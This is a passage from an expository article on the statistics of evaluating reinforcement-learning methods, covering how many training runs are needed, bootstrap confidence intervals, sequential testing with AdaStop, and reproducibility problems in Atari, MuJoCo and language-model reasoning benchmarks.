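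The paper calculates a confidence interval for the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap. This method resamples each task's runs separately, so that every task keeps the same number of runs, and recalculates the interquartile mean each time. The bootstrap is more reliable with many tasks combined than it is with one, but the paper still found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per task.

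The problem is worse on a single task. With only three runs, 1 in 27 bootstrap resamples (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times, and the same share consists of the highest score three times. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so the interval for the average runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

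Some researchers also apply the interquartile mean to the runs of a single task. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the score at each point of training is the average of the middle five of nine runs. This reduces the influence of unusual runs, but it can hide failures. Suppose method A scores 900 in seven runs and 0 in two, while method B scores 850 in all nine. A has the higher interquartile mean, 900 to 850, but B has the higher ordinary mean, 850 to 700, and most people who could train only one agent would choose B.

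Patterson and colleagues object to trimming for this reason. They saw rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. On Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site and accumulated huge penalties. On a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off immediately. Discarding such runs removes information about the algorithm's reliability. They accept the interquartile mean for collections of tasks, as its designers intended, because Atari games that are almost trivial or almost impossible can distort an average.

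Even across tasks, trimming can hide a method's first real progress on the hardest games, because most of the discarded lowest quarter of scores may come from those games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* therefore also recommends plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows both the failures and the exceptional successes. On a single task, the ordinary mean and the number of failed runs are more informative than a trimmed mean.

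### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow as runs are added. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which the agent must earn reward while limiting a cost, incurred by, for example, entering a dangerous area. They trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. For both reward and cost, they calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the average to either end) as a percentage of the average.

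Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the half-width was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten runs, it was around 5% on the two easiest tasks but about 30% on three others. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

These results don't show that five runs are enough, because an interval based on Student's t distribution narrows steeply at first in any experiment, as the estimate of the standard deviation quickly improves. For the same estimated standard deviation, the half-width is 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. Whether five runs are enough depends on how large the remaining uncertainty is compared with the difference between the methods. If two methods have similar averages and each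 has a half-width of 22%, they have to differ by about 31% before the interval for the difference excludes zero.

A narrow interval from a few runs can also be a coincidence. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. A researcher with only those three runs could not have detected this. Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs for their main comparisons. This was practical because the simulator runs on a graphics card, which let them finish hundreds of training runs in two weeks instead of nearly a year.

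### Adding runs until the result is clear

A researcher who doesn't know how large the difference is may want to start with a few runs and add more only if necessary. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each addition produces too many false positives, as it does when researchers add test episodes. If two methods are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after each of five equal batches of runs raises this to about 14%, and ten batches raise it to about 19%. If the researcher keeps adding runs and testing without limit, a false positive is almost certain eventually.

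Mathieu and colleagues' method, AdaStop, avoids this by dividing the 5% among the planned tests. Before starting, the researcher chooses the number of runs per batch and the maximum number of batches. The program tests for a difference after each batch and stops when it finds one or reaches the maximum.

Each decision uses a permutation test. If two methods produce the same distribution of scores, the method labels on the scores are arbitrary. The program therefore shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the difference between the averages each time, and checks whether the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones.

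With five runs per method, there are 126 ways to divide the ten scores into two equal groups, if it doesn't matter which group is which. In a plan with up to six batches, the first test may use a sixth of the 5% false-positive limit, or 0.83%, which is enough for only one division in 126 (0.79%). AdaStop can therefore stop after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. In later tests, it shuffles the labels within each batch and considers only shuffles that wouldn't have ended the experiment earlier. This keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5% when the two methods' score distributions are identical. AdaStop can also compare more than two methods while keeping the chance of any false positive within the same limit.

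Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published. With at most five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time, using an average of 12 runs per method. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for 80% power. AdaStop saved more runs when one method was clearly better. In another experiment, five runs per method were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah.

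AdaStop's guarantee covers differences between whole distributions, although researchers usually want to compare averages. In simulations with equal averages but different distributions, AdaStop reported a difference up to about 10% of the time when one method's runs fell into two equal groups. The rate rose to 20% when one method usually scored slightly below average but did very well in a tenth of its runs. Many reinforcement-learning methods have uneven distributions like these, so AdaStop results close to the threshold warrant some caution. Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for a maximum of at least 30 runs per method, although many comparisons will stop earlier. So far, AdaStop handles only one task at a time.

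Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the difference, because an experiment is more likely to stop when the observed difference happens to be large. If AdaStop reaches the maximum number of runs without finding a difference, the methods may still differ. On Hopper, it used all 30 runs of SAC and PPO without separating them. By the power formula, 30 runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so a smaller difference could easily have been missed.

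## How undersized evaluations led to results that could not be reproduced

Most published comparisons of reinforcement-learning methods have used ten runs or fewer. When other researchers repeated or re-analysed some of them, the differences between methods shrank, disappeared or reversed. A small sample isn't always the cause, because there are several ways to repeat an experiment, which can fail for different reasons.

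### Three ways to repeat an experiment

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "replicability" to mean getting exactly the same numbers by rerunning the original program. To achieve this for DQN, they had to control six sources of randomness: the starting weights, exploration, the environment, the random number of idle moves at the start of each episode, the selection of stored experience for each update, and the arithmetic on the graphics card, which can vary slightly from run to run. Repeated runs then ended with identical networks, but the same program produced a different learning curve on a different machine. Even a tiny difference can grow once it changes one of the agent's actions.

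A second approach is to write a new program from the published description. If the new program performs worse, the method may still be sound. The description may have left out an important detail, or one of the programs may contain a bug.

The third approach is to train new agents with new seeds and check whether the conclusion still holds. The size of the original experiment matters most here. Rerunning the original program with the same seeds cannot replace this test, because it will reproduce any win that came from lucky seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues make this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, and add that fixed seeds may suit some algorithms better than others. An exact rerun is still useful for finding the cause of a suspicious result.

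### Four algorithms on four robot tasks

Henderson and colleagues compared TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. ACKTR limits its policy updates much as TRPO does but calculates them with a different approximation. They used HalfCheetah and Hopper for most of their other experiments. Most results came from five runs of 2 million steps each, and they scored each run by its average return over the last 100 episodes.

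Using five runs was normal at the time. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues checked, five used between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best runs, such as the top two or three, which inflates scores. If a method's returns are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best two of five runs will average about 83 points above the method's true mean.

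The results varied widely even without such selection. DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. On Walker2d, ACKTR's average was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

Two of the published averages also seem to be wrong. The main table gives ACKTR 3,888 and PPO 3,043 on HalfCheetah, but the percentage comparisons with DDPG in the supplement imply about 3,110 and 2,430. Both published figures are 25% higher. Henderson and colleagues multiplied scores by 1.25 when they checked statistical power, so the enlarged scores may have ended up in the table by mistake.

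### Ten identical runs that looked like two methods

In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves looked as if they came from different methods, and the paper reports t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for the difference.

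With five runs per group, a t of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016 can't come from a single test. That t gives a p-value between about 0.00002 and 0.0008, depending on how unequal the groups' variances are. The paper describes the result as an average over all of training but doesn't give a formula. An average of p-values is not a p-value, so 0.0016 is not the probability of getting such a difference by chance. The points along the curves also aren't independent. If one group happens to include several runs that start badly and stay behind, the groups will differ at hundreds of points for the same reason.

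If the average is the plain mean of the p-values at each point, at least 97% of those values must have been below 0.05, since otherwise the mean would be higher. The gap between the groups therefore lasted through nearly all of training.

The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't show how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a random split puts the five best runs together less than 1% of the time. Henderson and colleagues also split runs of DDPG and runs on a second task, and their main text features the striking TRPO result. Colas and colleagues later measured false-positive rates of about 5 to 10%, which are better evidence of how often misleading results occur.

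### Faults that more runs don't correct

Some of the largest differences Henderson and colleagues found came from the software. They ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same policy network and mostly the same settings.

| TRPO implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

A new method that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would easily beat two of these versions of TRPO and lose to the third. The standard errors on HalfCheetah were between 140 and 317 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the original code and the other two.

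Network size could matter even more. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO's policy a larger network, its average return fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah. By a standard measure of distance between policies, each update changed the policy about 33 times as much as with the smaller network, so the other settings no longer suited the network. The original TRPO code did slightly better on Hopper with the larger network.

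In addition to extra runs and significance tests, Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended tuning each baseline until it at least matches its published performance, and checking new implementations against the original code. They considered it most important to report every hyperparameter, implementation detail and evaluation method. They did not recommend a specific number of runs, but suggested that power calculations could provide one.

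More runs reduce chance error, but they make a biased comparison more convincing. Suppose two methods are equally good, but better tuning gives one a 5-point advantage, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. A t-test will find a significant difference about 29% of the time with five runs per method, and almost always with 50. The researcher will then credit the method with an advantage that came from the tuning.

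Tomilin and colleagues found that tuning can greatly affect the results of algorithms designed to limit dangerous behaviour. On one task, three algorithms based on PPO received rewards of 25 to 34. Reducing PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81 and put them ahead of another algorithm, FOCOPS.

Researchers may not know that their settings differ. Castro found that ending Atari training episodes at the loss of a life can strongly affect DQN's results. Among popular libraries, this option is on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 and off in Dopamine and Gymnasium. A hundred runs in each library would measure the effect of the default very precisely.

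The choice of tasks can also determine which algorithm looks best. DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, so it would have looked best in a paper that used only HalfCheetah. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that which one scored higher depended on the subset. More runs on the same games can't show which subset is right. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which uses Hopper as its example, argues that researchers have not yet worked out what their benchmarks represent.

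### A hundred runs of five Atari agents

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much chance had affected published Atari rankings. They chose five agents designed for the budget of 100,000 steps: DER (van Hasselt and colleagues' adjusted version of Rainbow), OTR (another version of Rainbow), DrQ, CURL and SPR. They trained each agent 100 times on each of 26 games, for 13,000 runs in all, and tested every trained agent on 100 episodes. Most earlier studies with this budget had used three or five runs per game.

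They then repeatedly drew small random sets of runs from the 100 to see what results experiments of the usual size could have produced. Atari researchers usually rescaled scores so that random play was 0 and human play was 1, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median over games. These medians varied so much that several published values were far above or below what a typical experiment of the same size would produce.

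Two rankings came into question. The published medians put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. CURL's published median was also higher than DER's, but it came from the best of several evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. CURL's developers had used 20 runs per game, more than almost anyone else, but the extra runs couldn't correct an error in how they scored each run.

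Using few runs also biases the median. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ. The medians from many small experiments would therefore average out to a slightly wrong value. To see how many runs a reliable comparison takes, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with an imaginary agent whose scores were a fixed percentage higher. Detecting a 25% improvement with medians took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Using the interquartile mean instead required fewer runs.

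They also re-analysed published scores from other benchmarks:

- On Atari with 200 million frames, M-IQN's developers had reported a higher median than Rainbow's, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser also overlapped, although researchers generally considered C51 much better than DQN.
- On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.
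- On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, a run of UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating a run of PLR on a randomly chosen game, although its developers had reported an improvement. For several other reported improvements, the chance was between 50 and 70%.

This re-analysis makes the rankings less certain but doesn't reverse most of them. Two methods can really differ even if their intervals overlap or a single run of the better one often scores lower than a run of the other. If their averages differ by half a standard deviation, a run of the better method will score higher only about 64% of the time.

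### Language models and 30-question tests

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often test them on mathematics competitions with very few questions. The 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students, has 30, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines how a model words its answers. On AIME 2024, the scores of one model could vary by up to 15 points. (The paper calls this a standard deviation, but if answers are independent, a 30-question test can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so 15 is probably the full range.)

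Hardware also affected scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points, even when they averaged over several seeds.

They then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten tests for each small benchmark. Several of the models had been trained by reinforcement learning starting from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

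| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the retest none of the models was significantly better than R1-Distill. Differences in hardware, software or test settings may have contributed more to this discrepancy than having too few answers per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per question for the original AIME test, and averaging over that many should reduce the noise to a point or two.

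DeepScaleR's gain held up. Its lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times the standard error of the difference between two averages of ten tests each. Such gains look like noise in one of the paper's figures because it shows them against the spread of R1-Distill's scores on individual tests, which is much wider than the uncertainty of an average.

Reinforcement learning also helped models that hadn't already learned to reason by imitation. A method called Oat-Zero raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%. The retest therefore casts doubt on particular published gains, but not on the general claim that reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics.

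All these tests used models that others had already trained, so they can't show how much a method's results vary from one training run to the next. Some studies from 2026 repeated the training. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. The table gives Cue-GRPO's lead in percentage points, both in single-answer accuracy and in the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right.

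| Training seed | Lead with one answer | Lead with 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The seed in the main experiment happened to give the largest lead on both measures. With one answer, the gain disappeared in the other two runs. With 256 answers, the lead averaged 3.4 points (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 6.0), so that gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

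*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a gain that disappeared when training was repeated. The researchers trained an agent to use websites and tested it on 11 tasks, five times each. One version trained with GRPO seemed to beat the baseline, but the evidence weakened once the analysis accounted for correlation between attempts at the same task. Six new training runs averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the original run had a lucky seed.

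GRPO can also fail outright with some seeds. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle. Two of the four GRPO runs ended at 7.7% accuracy and the other two at 43 to 47%. A study with one seed could have reported either result as GRPO's performance. Two methods that adjusted puzzle difficulty during training avoided such failures, although with four seeds this may be partly luck.

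Other results have been much more stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, using three different selections of training tests and three seeds for each. The standard deviation of success rates between seeds was up to about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5 and 50.2% over six benchmarks, but ranged from 24.2 to 26.5% on AIME 2024 alone. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the effect of a few lucky answers on any one of them.

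Large gains are also easier to confirm. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a carefully tuned method that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. With three seeds and 300 test questions, GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on every set of training problems.

### Whether to run more benchmarks or fewer

Agarwal and colleagues want researchers to keep comparing agents on benchmarks but to report the uncertainty. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that reliable benchmarking is computationally feasible. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated smaller experiments by sampling 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and checked whether bootstrap confidence intervals contained each algorithm's true overall score.

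When all tasks counted equally, the intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, they were 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues also tried weighting the tasks so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights favoured it. With this weighting, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more. Influential papers had often used one, three or five runs per task, so Jordan and colleagues estimated that reliable intervals alone would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

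They also object that a benchmark shows which algorithm scored higher but not why, and they recommend more experiments that test how an algorithm works. In one example, an agent explored a small four-room maze where a nearby goal was worth 5 points and a more distant one 10. Some agents earned a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and others started episodes in places they had rarely visited. Jordan and colleagues asked whether these methods improved the policy everywhere or only along the agent's usual routes. Starting in rarely visited places improved it over more of the maze, which a final score from the usual starting point would not have revealed.

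Castro agrees that researchers should concentrate less on performance. He points out that most of them ultimately want methods that work on new problems, not a superhuman Atari player, and they can't tell from a high score which parts of a method will carry over. He would keep using Atari games to study how agents learn, even though scores have become hard to improve.

But the estimates of hundreds or thousands of runs come from a demanding test. Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank several algorithms, some of them almost equally good, and required all the confidence intervals to be correct at once. To meet that requirement, the bootstrap has to estimate very extreme percentiles, which it does poorly with few runs. Their results show that a clearly superior algorithm takes fewer runs to identify. Five or ten runs may be enough to compare two methods whose performance differs greatly on one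 task.

Faster simulation is another answer to the objection that more runs take too much computation. It let Tomilin and colleagues do 20 runs per method and tune extensively. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that cheaper computation will solve the problem in general, since researchers tend to move on to harder tasks. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time with the standard method, and a single large language-model run can take far more.

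Experiments on how algorithms work need adequate samples too. Jordan and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times in their maze, which was practical only because the maze is tiny. When only one run is feasible, they suggest pausing it, trying different exploration methods briefly from the same point, and measuring what each changes. This answers a narrower question, because another run might have reached a different point. They give examples of useful findings from such experiments but no figures on how often the findings hold in larger tasks.

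Benchmarks also have uses that explanatory experiments can't easily replace. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) argues that they direct research towards common problems and expose failures that lead to new theory. An engineer choosing between two methods also needs to know which performs better, even if nobody can explain why. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check whether an idea works outside a controlled experiment, but would have researchers make weaker claims about which algorithm is best.

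### Reporting practice by 2026

Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, and found that 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. Researchers now report uncertainty more often, but there is less evidence that they do more runs. At ICML in 2022, most of the MuJoCo papers that Mathieu and colleagues counted still used three to five runs. According to Tanaka and Mahmood, bootstrap intervals around the interquartile mean had become one of the most popular measures of uncertainty by 2026. They complain that many papers still leave out how much individual runs differ on a single task.

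Recent language-model papers often take their main results from one training run and put repeated runs in an appendix. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) did so, repeating training with three seeds for each of six methods on two models and separately repeating the tests with three evaluation seeds. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) repeated training only for its new method. The three extra runs each averaged between 64.16 and 64.21%, about 3.9 points above a single GRPO run. Their close agreement doesn't show how much GRPO varies between runs, so an unlucky GRPO run could account for part of the gap.

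*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training both GRPO and its new method, VEPO, with the same three seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.6. Three seeds were enough to establish a lead because the differences were consistent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, VEPO led a stronger rival, AEPO, by only 0.4 points on one measure, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1, and the paper describes the two methods as competitive. It is unclear how common such careful comparisons have become without a systematic count of papers from 2026.
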